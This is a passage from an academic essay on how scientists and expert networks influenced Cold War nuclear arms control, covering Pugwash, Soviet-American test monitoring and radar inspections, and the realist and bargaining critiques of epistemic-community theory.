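The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gave personal contact between American and Soviet scientists a much larger role than Adler, whose account does not depend on it. Using Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western participants, he concluded that transnational networks of scientists, doctors and activists at times had a crucial influence on Soviet policy. They supplied a closed society with information and ideas, and encouraged its leaders to respond to the United States with moderation.

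These networks were looser than Haas's epistemic communities. A doctor who campaigned against nuclear war and a seismologist who measured explosions could belong to the same network without sharing any standards for judging whether a claim was valid.

Evangelista and Adler agree about where some of the ideas came from. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recall that Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not at first accept deterrence through mutual retaliation, and that American participants worked hard to persuade them. Adler sees Washington's adoption of the theory as the decisive step, whereas Evangelista thinks it was persuasion inside the Soviet system by Soviet scientists who had talked to foreigners and could take what they learned to the leadership. To test this, Evangelista compared several issues from the 1950s onwards to see whether moderate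 policies appeared more often where a network was active and had a political opportunity to influence policy.

### Why a closed state could be easier to influence

In the 1970s, political scientists who studied contacts across borders expected them to matter mostly in democracies, and on subjects other than security. By that reasoning, foreign scientists should have had almost no chance of affecting Soviet nuclear policy. Evangelista's chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) offers a theory of why they could.

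The explanation concerns domestic structure, or how a state organises political authority and its relations with society. Anyone with a new policy idea has to reach powerful people, who must then be able to put it into effect. Access is fairly easy in the United States, where a scientist can approach hundreds of members of Congress, officials and journalists, but many of these people can also block a policy. In the Soviet Union, hardly any foreigner could reach someone with power. But if an idea reached the general secretary and he liked it, few institutions could stop him from adopting it or from dropping it just as quickly.

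Evangelista (1995) concluded in *The paradox of state strength* that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, scientists who favoured disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them implemented.

### Who attended the meetings, and who listened in

The Pugwash meetings, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first, grew out of a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein. Scientists were supposed to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, but documents that Evangelista found in the Communist Party's archives show that the party controlled Soviet attendance. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's secretary general, wrote to Moscow to propose a meeting that might help with technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. Three weeks later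 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the party's Central Committee to let a delegation go. The committee's Secretariat took up the request on 23 February.

The American government interfered too, though less. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the State Department in the early 1960s barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash. At other times, American participants stayed close to the White House because this made them more interesting to foreigners.

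Party control meant that Soviet delegates were people the leadership trusted, so officials might listen to them when they came home, though it is also a reason to doubt that they could speak freely. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group, wrote in a 1972 report that participants "can unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled these problems. The report, quoted in the slides *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023), credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six treaties. Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so his list is poor evidence of what caused the treaties, but it suggests he expected Soviet officials to count influence on treaties in Pugwash's favour.

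Smaller groups formed alongside the large conferences. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash, could concentrate on the two countries' own forces. In June 1981 the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control began meeting a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel reported that these meetings helped persuade the Soviet government to suspend tests of anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, and that the draft treaty it submitted to the United Nations that month drew a good deal on a model written by two American physicists, Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. If von Hippel is right, such meetings could influence Soviet policy even before a reformer led the country, at least on a proposal that would also have restrained an American programme.

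Repeated meetings mattered because neither side could tell at first whether the other was sincere. When von Hippel and three colleagues from the Federation of American Scientists, a small campaigning organisation, went to Moscow in November 1983, they worried that their hosts would use them for propaganda. In the interview *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), he recalls that a day of talks convinced him otherwise. Their host, Evgeny Velikhov, was a vice president of the Soviet Academy who worked on nuclear fusion, a field in which Soviet and American physicists had resumed contact in the 1950s. He had visited Princeton often and wore a Princeton tie to meet the Americans. Earlier holders of his posts had been active in Pugwash. The Americans had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev, and they hoped that Velikhov had influence but did not know whether he did.

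Von Hippel and Velikhov knew each other well enough to skip the formalities. In April 1986 von Hippel went with a group of parliamentarians to see the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. There were tea, cookies and polite statements, and von Hippel could not tell whether the meeting had achieved anything. He then took the group to Velikhov, who first asked whether they had any good ideas, and one of the parliamentarians remarked afterwards, "You scientists can talk to each other!"

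In February 1987 von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation, visited the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just allowed back from internal exile. The KGB had bugged the apartment, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages that were mostly facts about the balance of forces, so the surveillance may have brought the Americans' information directly to him. Soviet diplomats were also short of such information. When von Hippel brought them copies of *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon publication with illustrations of Soviet weapons sites, one exclaimed that their own defence ministry would not let them have it.

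### Velikhov's committee and the reply to Star Wars

President Reagan's plan for a nationwide missile defence, announced in March 1983 and soon known as Star Wars, gave these contacts a purpose. Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He wanted Soviet scientists to make the case against missile defence to Washington, with American scientists as go-betweens, just as American scientists had tried to talk their Soviet colleagues out of it twenty years earlier. The effort failed, and von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible".

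The committee had more success at home. Under Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, it calculated that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with countermeasures that cost far less than the defence itself. It published the analysis in 1986, which was so unusual that angry citizens wrote to demand that its members be prosecuted for giving away secrets. Gorbachev announced an "asymmetric response" along these lines and declined to build a Soviet version of Star Wars.

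The Americans cannot take much credit for that decision, because Soviet experts could have reached the same answer on their own. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a memoir by three participants, reports that the Soviet leadership had already brought Velikhov into reviews that found serious weaknesses in similar Soviet proposals.

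Outside advice probably mattered more to a different question, whether Moscow should refuse to cut its missiles until Reagan gave up Star Wars. Stone argued in Moscow in April 1985 that the cuts should come first, because Congress would lose interest in a missile defence once the missiles began to disappear. Gorbachev still insisted on the link at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, which failed over it. Sakharov publicly urged him to drop it in February 1987. That December Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles without any American promise about Star Wars. By then, according to the memoirs of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, Shevardnadze was ready to drop the link for long-range missiles too, against Akhromeyev's advice. The scientists had been making the argument for more than two years,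 so access to the leadership did not always bring quick results.

### The test moratorium and the stations near Semipalatinsk

Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Von Hippel thinks the precedent may have been Nikita Khrushchev's 1958 moratorium, which President Eisenhower joined. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, says the idea did not come from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries and gives part of the credit to international groups of scientists and doctors. Both the precedent and these groups could have influenced Gorbachev.

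Reagan's administration refused to join and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. Verifying compliance had long been an obstacle. In the early 1960s the two governments failed to ban underground tests partly because Washington wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow would allow only two or three. American opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviets could hide a test by setting it off during an earthquake.

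Better seismology had weakened that argument. On 14 September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a small Soviet test at nearly the same time. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, the earthquake masked the test. Earthquakes are weaker at higher frequencies, and between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz the test appeared as a sharp spike, although its yield was only half a kiloton, a few percent of the Hiroshima bomb's. High-frequency instruments near the test site could therefore make cheating much harder.

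At a conference in Copenhagen in the autumn of 1985, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that outsiders might be allowed to monitor the Soviet test site. Von Hippel found three candidates. An international group of parliamentarians could take part only if the United States joined the moratorium, and a seismologist at the US Geological Survey needed his government's support. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, and its physicist Thomas Cochran. The Soviet foreign ministry had already turned Cochran down. Stone advised him to try the Academy of Sciences instead, and Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

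This case best illustrates Evangelista's argument about domestic structure. In the Soviet Union, a ministry had said no, but a scientist with access to the leader got the project under way in less than two months. Soviet seismologists had to wait two years before they could do the same work in Nevada. Evangelista notes that in the United States, middle- and low-level officials made many of the decisions by standing rules, whatever their superiors thought of the project. Routine visas ran into trouble even though exports of sensitive equipment went through smoothly.

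The most famous story about the project comes from Velikhov, as retold by von Hippel. In this story, Gorbachev consulted the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor nuclear activities. Afterwards he suggested to Velikhov that they not go ahead, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Von Hippel and colleagues gave a less dramatic account in 2026, in which Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend before he signed. Both accounts could be true if some lower authority approved the project and the Politburo heard about it late. But the source for the remark is Velikhov's own account, which flatters him.

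Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 probably also contributed to Gorbachev's decisions to extend the moratorium and support the monitoring.

The stations showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitoring on its territory, more than a year before the INF Treaty. They did not persuade Reagan to join the moratorium, and Gorbachev allowed Soviet testing to resume in February 1987. They had a larger effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who worked on the measure, remembers its passage as a complete surprise even to supporters of a ban (*Christopher Paine Oral History*). Von Hippel quotes an official in Reagan's Pentagon who said his office had opposed the project because verification was its main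 public objection to a test ban, and the NRDC was out to undermine that objection.

A similar law took another six years to pass the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Soviets had carried out their last test in 1990, following mass protests in Kazakhstan against the test site. Velikhov joked about flying a hundred thousand Kazakhs to Washington to demonstrate at the White House. The seismologists had removed an excuse for testing, but protests in Kazakhstan and legislation in the United States were needed to help end it.

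### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States had complained for years about a large radar the Soviets were building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. The Pentagon said the Krasnoyarsk radar could direct such a defence, while Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

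In September 1987 Velikhov took an NRDC delegation, with three members of Congress and two American journalists, to see the Krasnoyarsk radar. They found that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion and that the radar's wavelength was too long for directing interceptors. The experts also found the Soviet explanation implausible and thought the radar best suited to early warning, which Evangelista confirms was its original purpose. Both governments' public accounts had been wrong, and a visit of a few hours did more to clarify the radar's purpose than years of accusations had.

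The visit did not settle the legal question, since an early-warning radar in the middle of Siberia still violated the treaty. Shevardnadze admitted the violation two years later, and the government began to tear the radar down. The scientists made the radar look less threatening, which could have reduced the pressure to remove it. But once foreigners had seen what it was, the Soviet government could hardly keep calling it a space tracker. The record doesn't show how much this mattered compared with official American pressure. By 1989 Sagdeev was an informal adviser to Shevardnadze, so the network at least had a way to reach him.

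### The Black Sea experiment

The last of these demonstrations began with a mistake. The Soviet government wanted a treaty on long-range weapons to cover nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. The director of a Soviet institute told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from kilometres away, and Velikhov repeated the claim to Gorbachev without checking it. In December 1987, Gorbachev announced that Soviet scientists had solved the problem.

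Sagdeev thought the method was nonsense. Two months later, the Committee of Soviet Scientists brought a paper to a joint workshop in Florida. The paper found no technical basis for what Gorbachev had said, which is strong evidence of the Soviet scientists' independence. The episode also shows a danger in the kind of access Evangelista describes, because bad ideas can reach the top of a centralised state as easily as good ones.

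The two sides then tested what detectors could do. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy put a nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launcher on the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. Cochran's team placed a detector on the launch tube and measured gamma rays, whose energies reveal which isotopes of uranium and plutonium are present. This took about twenty minutes. A Soviet group flew past in a helicopter with a neutron detector and detected the warhead at distances of up to 70 metres, where the signal was about one neutron per second. Another Soviet team tried to detect it from a passing ship and failed.

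The conditions were favourable, with an unshielded launcher in the open above the deck, and 70 metres is far short of kilometres. The gamma-ray measurement also revealed more than its organisers intended. Yulii Khariton, head of the main Soviet weapons laboratory, had objected that American designers might work out the warhead's construction, and designers at the Livermore laboratory did find a design that matched the data fairly well, as von Hippel and Kurokawa report.

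The experiment supported the Soviet position, but the Americans still refused to include these missiles in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. They agreed only to a limit of 880 deployed missiles per side and a yearly exchange of figures. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) found a similar pattern in American policy, where protest movements could help put a subject on the agenda but had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began.

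### Who persuaded whom

In October 1987 von Hippel and three West Europeans wrote to Gorbachev to propose that both alliances cut the tanks, aircraft and artillery that could be used to invade. Gorbachev replied that this was very close to his own thinking. In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and a 1990 treaty followed much the same plan as the letter.

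Soviet analysts were already arguing for such a defence, which makes the letter less clear evidence of foreign influence. One of them was Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of the institute that advised the Kremlin on the United States. Kokoshin had urged von Hippel to say more about the idea in a speech to Gorbachev that February, and they drafted a few sentences together in the car. Von Hippel suspects that Kokoshin may have planted the idea of the letter too. Soviet reformers could use respected foreigners to support what they already wanted. Evangelista still counts this as influence, since a reformer with foreign support may win an argument that he would otherwise lose, but this is a weaker claim than saying that foreigners changed Soviet minds.

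Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, had a more cynical explanation for the new openness. He believed the Soviets had decided that they would learn more from inspections than the Americans would. Evangelista answers that the Krasnoyarsk visit was a unilateral concession, since the Soviets inspected no American sites in return. That rules out Nitze's explanation for this visit, but not the possibility that Gorbachev wanted a cheaper foreign policy and found the scientists useful for getting one. Evangelista's own 2023 list of influences on Soviet-American cooperation includes the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and rough equality in weapons.

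Historians can confirm the public events independently. *Pravda* reported Gorbachev's meeting with the scientists in July 1986, and *The New York Times* described the radar. The private conversations are harder to check. Evangelista's account of them draws on interviews with Velikhov, Sagdeev and their American partners, so it is not fully independent of theirs. He also used the memoirs of Akhromeyev and a former deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kornienko, who resisted some of the concessions and had no reason to exaggerate the scientists' importance. Pugwash is even harder to study. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research.

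### What changed when the Soviet system opened

After 1989, neither Soviet scientists who favoured disarmament nor their opponents needed the party's permission to argue their case. Military officers in the new legislature argued for continued nuclear testing, and supporters of missile defence in each country could look for allies in the other. Velikhov could no longer change policy just by persuading the general secretary. In the epigraph to Evangelista's 1995 chapter, Shevardnadze explains that orders from above work only where people share interests with the centre or are tied to it by "bonds of obedience and fear". The Americans, meanwhile, gained influence at home as their Russian counterparts lost it. Evangelista gives Paine, Cochran and von Hippel much of the credit for President Clinton's reversal of earlier policy on testing.

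One success does not fit this pattern, because direct contact worked even though the Soviet state was falling apart. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that Moscow could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Under the resulting agreement, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion between 1993 and 2013. Neff's proposal had the advantage of paying the ministry that had to carry it out.

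Evangelista reasoned that if Russia became centralised again, outsiders should regain influence, other things being equal. Vladimir Putin concentrated power after 1999, but this made it easier for him to keep foreign scientists out, just as centralisation had made it easier for Gorbachev to let them in. Their visits to the nuclear weapons institutes almost stopped because the intelligence services suspected them of spying.

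## The argument that power and interests decide and experts only assist

Adler and Evangelista disagree about how arms control ideas reached Moscow, but both think that experts changed what governments did. Sceptics agree that experts were actively involved, but doubt that the outcome would have been different without them. In their view, a government that wants a treaty will find people to draft it, and those people's names will then appear throughout the record.

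Haas himself granted that power affects how far states follow expert advice. The dispute is therefore about how much influence experts still have, and the sceptics think they have very little.

### What nuclear weapons could teach without experts

The political scientist Steve Weber had a simpler explanation for cooperation between the superpowers. He started from structural realism, the theory that states' behavior depends mainly on how power is distributed among them and on the absence of any government above them. In *Realism, Détente, and Nuclear Weapons* (1990), he argued that nuclear deterrence had changed this structure. Two states that could destroy each other had a common interest in keeping the system from collapse, and he described them as its joint custodians. On this view, the weapons were enough to make both governments careful. Kennedy and Khrushchev backed away from war over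 Cuba in 1962 because they were afraid of it, and they would have been just as afraid without RAND's work.

Adler replies that leaders have to interpret a structure before they can respond to it. With no nuclear war to learn from, they depended on somebody's theory, and Americans had drawn very different theories from the same bombs. A leader can infer from the power of a hydrogen bomb that war would be a catastrophe, but not whether a shield around his capital makes that catastrophe more or less likely. Most people would first guess that it makes it less likely. Weber's theory therefore explains the superpowers' caution better than Adler's does, but it explains less well why they would limit defences.

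The reply is incomplete because leaders can interpret their situation without an epistemic community. A general staff can work out that its interceptors will not stop an attack, and leaders may correct mistaken ideas after twenty years of crises and military budgets. Adler needs evidence that Soviet leaders would not have reached the same conclusion by themselves, or would have reached it much later. Comparisons with other nuclear rivals offer little help. Officials in India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, could read Schelling, so restraint between the two countries might come from the weapons or from what their officials had read.

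Adler and Haas do not deny that power matters. They suggest that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create.

### Experts as a party to the bargaining

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, accepted that experts matter but thought that Haas and his colleagues had left out how experts get their way. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers". Its members care less about material gains than about recruiting allies until their coalition is strong enough to get a particular policy adopted. They ultimately exert their influence through bargaining, but he complained that the epistemic communities approach has practically no theory of bargaining.

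His own approach is to look at the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that both sides would prefer to no deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments A and B are negotiating a ceiling on the interceptors each may deploy. A wants a high ceiling and will not go below 200, while B wants a low one and will not go above 100, so no ceiling suits both. A's experts then convince A that a large defence would only provoke a build-up. A becomes willing to go as low as 50, and both governments would now accept any ceiling from 50 to 100.

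The experts have made an agreement possible but have not decided its terms. A would still like 100 and B would still like 50. What they agree on depends on which of them would lose less by walking away, and on what else each can offer or threaten. Sebenius objected that researchers usually treat cooperation as something that either happens or does not, and so miss the conflict over who gets the better terms.

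The example also shows why a hawk in A might resent these experts, since only A changed its position. If B's government listens to no experts, A's experts have made a deal more likely by lowering what their own country will accept. This is a serious problem for a national epistemic community facing a rival state, and agreement among scientists does not solve it unless they have influence on both sides.

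Supporters of Haas's approach can answer that bargaining theory does not explain why A's minimum fell from 200 to 50. Sebenius concedes that negotiation analysis, like game theory, does not explain where preferences come from, though it allows them to change. He credits the epistemic communities approach with helping to explain the players' interests and for its emphasis on perceptions and learning in a negotiation. The two approaches fit together fairly well, which is less surprising given that Sebenius traces negotiation analysis partly to *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 book by Schelling, one of the leading arms controllers in Adler's account.

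Sebenius's objection is stronger against the idea that experts are detached advisers. Dunlop concludes that consensual knowledge may have its full effect only with help from other groups that are better at politics. The scientists who joined residents in opposing the Sentinel missile defence sites acted as Sebenius would expect.

### Leaders choose the experts who suit them

A more cynical objection is that leaders decide first and consult afterwards. *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies* (Yee, 1996) cites the political scientist John Odell's observation that politicians often use science selectively to justify policies they chose on other grounds. Stephen Krasner, a prominent realist, went further in writing about the origins of the modern state system. He held that ideas "legitimated political practices that were already facts on the ground" (quoted in *Much Ado About Ideas*, Jacobsen,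 1995).

Leaders can also get rid of advisers. In 1973 President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, some of whose members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. The committee's survival depended on presidential support, even though it had seemed a good example of institutionalized expertise.

John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, published in the same journal issue as Adler's article, provides the best historical case for this objection. British and American economists, many of them followers of John Maynard Keynes, helped design the monetary system that governments adopted at Bretton Woods in 1944. The economists agreed with one another to a remarkable extent. But their governments were quarrelling over trade, especially the preferential tariffs within the British Empire, and the experts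 made progress on money, where the political conflict was milder. Haas called this a "limiting case", in which experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". Dunlop classes the economists as a "governmental" community, one that decision-makers assembled for a purpose they had already chosen.

Nuclear weapons are a highly prominent political issue, not just a technical one. Ronald Krebs, whom Cross quotes, thought that experts might dominate questions such as the consequences of pollution or the details of using military force, but that leaders seldom learn about the basic issues of international relations from experts. Haas reports a similar finding from research on officials who cooperate across borders. The links between these officials weakened as their issues became more prominent and came to resemble any other question of high politics.

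Krebs's distinction is harder to apply than it looks. Dunlop separates control over the ends of a policy from control over the means, and a government may keep the first while experts acquire the second. American presidents could decide without physicists that they should try to prevent the destruction of the United States. Whether a missile defence would serve that end was a question about means, and so a technical detail in Krebs's sense, but it was also a basic issue because the answer determined which weapons the country built and what it could offer Moscow.

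In some cases, though, the experts' idea seems to have come before the governments' interest in it. Cross recounts how specialists persuaded governments to include services, such as banking and telecommunications, in world trade negotiations. Governments had not previously spoken of services as trade, and they regarded liberalisation as risky. American companies that sold services abroad also pressed for the change, so ideas were not the only cause, but Krasner's description fits the case poorly because the practice was not yet established. Jacobsen quotes an older compromise from the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that interests directly govern what people do, but that ideas, like railway switchmen, have often determined the track along which interests push them.

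### The same ideas in different capitals

Thomas Risse-Kappen showed in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994) that the same ideas can have much more influence in one country than in another, so merit alone does not explain their success. He studied the end of the Cold War, when American arms controllers, European peace researchers and left-of-centre parties were promoting ideas such as common security, the view that neither side can make itself safe at the other's expense. These ideas had a large effect on Soviet policy and considerable influence in West Germany, but much less in Washington. Like Evangelista, Risse-Kappen attributed the difference to each country's political institutions and the coalitions that advocates could build there.

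Kathryn Sikkink found the same unevenness in economic policy, in work that Yee describes. The United Nations' economic commission for Latin America advised governments across the region, and its recommendations had most influence in Brazil and Chile and less in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Sikkink doubted that the quality of the commission's diagnosis could explain the pattern. New ideas did better where they fitted existing ideas and ideologies.

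Haas had anticipated this objection. He wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", and compared the carriers to baggage handlers and gatekeepers. His account does not require the best argument to win, so Risse-Kappen's evidence completes it more than it refutes it.

Yee thinks the concession creates a new problem. In Haas's account, experts gain influence by taking positions in government, so their success may be due to bureaucratic power rather than their ideas. Similarly, once governments have written an idea into laws and procedures, Yee thinks it is more accurate to say that the institution affects policy than that the idea does.

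The best answer to this argument is to compare people who held the same office. Jerome Wiesner, as Kennedy's science adviser, was sceptical of missile defence. George Keyworth, who held the post under Reagan and was close to Edward Teller, supported Reagan's plan for one. The office gave both men access to the president, but their beliefs explain why they gave opposite advice. This does not fully answer the sceptics of expert influence, because Kennedy and Reagan each chose his adviser knowing roughly what advice he would get.

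### When the knowledge is itself political

Haas had himself studied the protection of the ozone layer, which seemed one of the clearest examples of scientists leading governments. Karen Litfin re-examined it in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. Researchers had not yet established its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the negotiators officially did not take the hole into account. Litfin argued that the science of the time was compatible with several policies. In her account, "knowledge brokers", often officials at the American environmental agency, did much of the work of translating the research for policymakers, and they presented it as a reason for precaution. The hole made their case for precaution much more convincing.

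This weakens any claim that scientific consensus produced the treaty. It is less damaging to Haas's broader claim, because brokers who interpret uncertain evidence in light of their own values are doing what he says an epistemic community does. Still, Litfin gives a reason to look closely at who interprets the evidence, since that person may be a mid-level official who has written no scientific papers.

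Experts' views also vary with their politics and nationality. Dunlop cites a survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their position on the left-right spectrum and their national context. In Dunlop's own studies of growth hormones for cattle and a hormone that raises milk production, European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and the two sides used these interpretations to justify different policies. Experts from hostile states who work on weapons have more reason to see the evidence as their governments do than experts from allied states who disagree about beef and milk.

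Jeremy Youde's research on AIDS in South Africa describes an even sharper division. Most AIDS researchers held that HIV causes the disease and that governments should provide antiretroviral drugs. A smaller group rejected this, and President Thabo Mbeki invited some of its members to join an advisory panel in 2000. Youde calls the group a "counter-epistemic community" because its members had credentials, shared causal beliefs and a policy of their own.

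The case undermines the hope that expertise will bring governments together, since any government that dislikes the mainstream view may find qualified people who reject it. But it does not show that experts lack influence. If the dissidents encouraged Mbeki to delay treatment, their influence was considerable and very harmful. If he had already decided and then sought them out, the case illustrates the objection that leaders choose their experts. Outsiders could at least tell which group was right in South Africa, because patients who took the drugs lived longer, whereas governments choosing between rival schools of nuclear strategy had no such evidence.

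### The difficulty of proving influence

Much of this disagreement persists because influence is hard to observe. Jacobsen reviewed the 1992 journal issue together with two books on ideas in foreign and trade policy. He thought these works showed that ideas and interests are closely intertwined, but he called "misconceived and unproved" the bolder thesis that ideas have a force independent of all interests.

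Part of the difficulty is that researchers tend to notice an epistemic community after a government has adopted its policy, and to overlook equally distinguished experts whose advice was ignored. Dunlop points out that Haas's cases are extreme examples, which show the most that experts can achieve. They can show that influence is possible, but not how common it is or what causes it. Even if every successful community was united and well connected, we can't conclude that these traits led to success without checking whether the unsuccessful ones shared them.

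Haas's definition makes this worse because it requires authority, and a group that officials ignore may not seem to qualify. Yee complains that the approach assumes officials find the experts persuasive, when it ought to test this. It also assumes that the experts agree with one another, but several scholars he cites say such agreement is the exception in security policy.

Researchers have tried three ways of connecting a belief to a decision, and Yee finds fault with each. The simplest is correlation. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that when American public opinion changed, policy moved the same way within about a year in 66 percent of their cases. This suggests that opinion influences policy, but some third factor may have changed both.

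In a second method, the congruence procedure, a researcher works out what a belief implies and checks whether the decision matches. Yuen Foong Khong used it to study how the memory of the Korean War affected American decisions on Vietnam. He concluded that the analogy with Korea led officials to choose moderate military options over harsher ones. Yee objects that fear of a nuclear war with China and the Soviet Union, together with reluctance to mobilise the reserves, could have produced the same choices. A historian of missile defence has the same problem, since a leader who believes defences are destabilising and one who thinks they cost too much will both vote to limit them.

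The third method, and the one Haas recommends, is process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through memoranda, meetings and drafts. Yee argues that it shows which steps officials took but not how their beliefs caused them to take those steps. Almost no historical explanation would meet that standard. If a minister opposes a policy in March, reads a paper in April and repeats its argument to the president in May while nothing else has changed, most historians would reasonably conclude that the paper mattered.

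A more practical worry is that archives may exaggerate the importance of experts even when every document in them is genuine. Jacobsen cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, who recalled a whole dimension of policy discussion that officials almost never wrote down for fear of leaks. They would be most anxious to hide electoral calculations, favours to contractors and rivalry between services, but they could safely record a respectable technical argument.

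The best remedy, though laborious, is to make the comparison Haas asked for with countries that had no such experts. Where no such country exists, researchers can systematically consider what would have happened without the experts. Dunlop also recommends a more modest standard, judging experts by what officials learned from them rather than by whether a treaty followed. This makes influence easier to detect but concedes much to the sceptics, because a minister can learn a great deal and still do what voters want.

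Experts' influence should be judged by the same standard whether cooperation succeeds or fails. Many of the joint nuclear programmes that American and Russian scientists supported in the 1990s later faltered. According to the thesis *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, people have often blamed this on high-level politics and changing national interests. They may be right. But if scholars credit experts whenever cooperation works and blame politics whenever it fails, no outcome could prove their theory wrong.

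### Cross's revision of the theory

Cross set out to repair the theory in 2013 without abandoning it. She treats epistemic communities as stronger or weaker, where earlier researchers had mostly asked whether one existed. As well as the political circumstances, she wants researchers to look inside the group. Her hypothesis that cohesion produces influence relies on professionalism, which she divides into four things a researcher can look for:

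- how competitively the profession selects its members and how thoroughly it trains them
- how often they meet, and whether they do so informally and in small groups
- how far they share professional norms, such as procedures for reaching consensus
- whether they have a common culture, with a sense of purpose and of identifying with one another

No single item on this list is essential, and the overall strength is what counts. Someone could use the list to score a group before learning whether it got its way, and could score failed groups too. That would answer much of the complaint about studying only successes.

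Her favourite examples come from the European Union. The generals and admirals who represent their countries on its military committee have similar training and careers, and told her that they had no trouble reaching consensus. When a government sends firm instructions that contradict what the group has agreed, the senior officer may stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions. This is evidence that professional loyalties can compete with national ones. But their governments are already allies and have agreed to build a common defence policy, so the officers have much less to overcome than officers from rival states would.

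American and Soviet physicists would have a mixed score. They had rigorous training in the same science, and some knew each other well, but their meetings lasted days and were often years apart, and the Communist Party decided which Soviet scientists could attend. Closer ties might not have helped, because experts from rival states have to be credible both at home and abroad, and the two can conflict. A Soviet delegate who visibly identified with American colleagues would have been less useful to them once the security services noticed.

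Cross also takes a broader view of uncertainty. Haas expected experts to gain influence mainly after a shock, whereas she regards uncertainty as the normal condition of international politics. A crisis may lead officials to call for experts without making them more likely to follow the advice. In her example, scientists finally agreed on the cause of cholera in the late 1890s, and governments were then able to adopt international sanitary rules for the first time, without a new emergency to prompt them. Some of Haas's own material supports her. He cites research finding that leaders who had to make quick decisions about national survival during crises tended to rely on simplified images of reality that were very hard to change.

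If uncertainty is always present, as the broader view holds, it cannot explain why Eisenhower turned to the scientists in 1957 and Nixon resisted them in 1969. Cohesion would then have to explain most of the difference, which is a problem for this view because the American arms controllers were so divided.

She also counts diplomats, generals and clergy as experts, because she argues that society's recognition of their knowledge matters more than whether it is scientific. This blurs the line between experts and those who hold power. A sceptic who believes that military establishments decide nuclear policy could accept that generals are an epistemic community without changing their view.

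Some of the research that Cross surveys finds that experts do better when they have respected quantitative data and are studying a natural system rather than a social one. Missile defence is a difficult mixture by these criteria, because physics and measurement can show how a radar performs but not how a frightened government will respond.

### What each side would have to find

None of these objections can be settled in general, but each implies something about what the record of a particular case should contain.

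| Point in dispute | Would support the sceptics | Would support the experts' influence |
|---|---|---|
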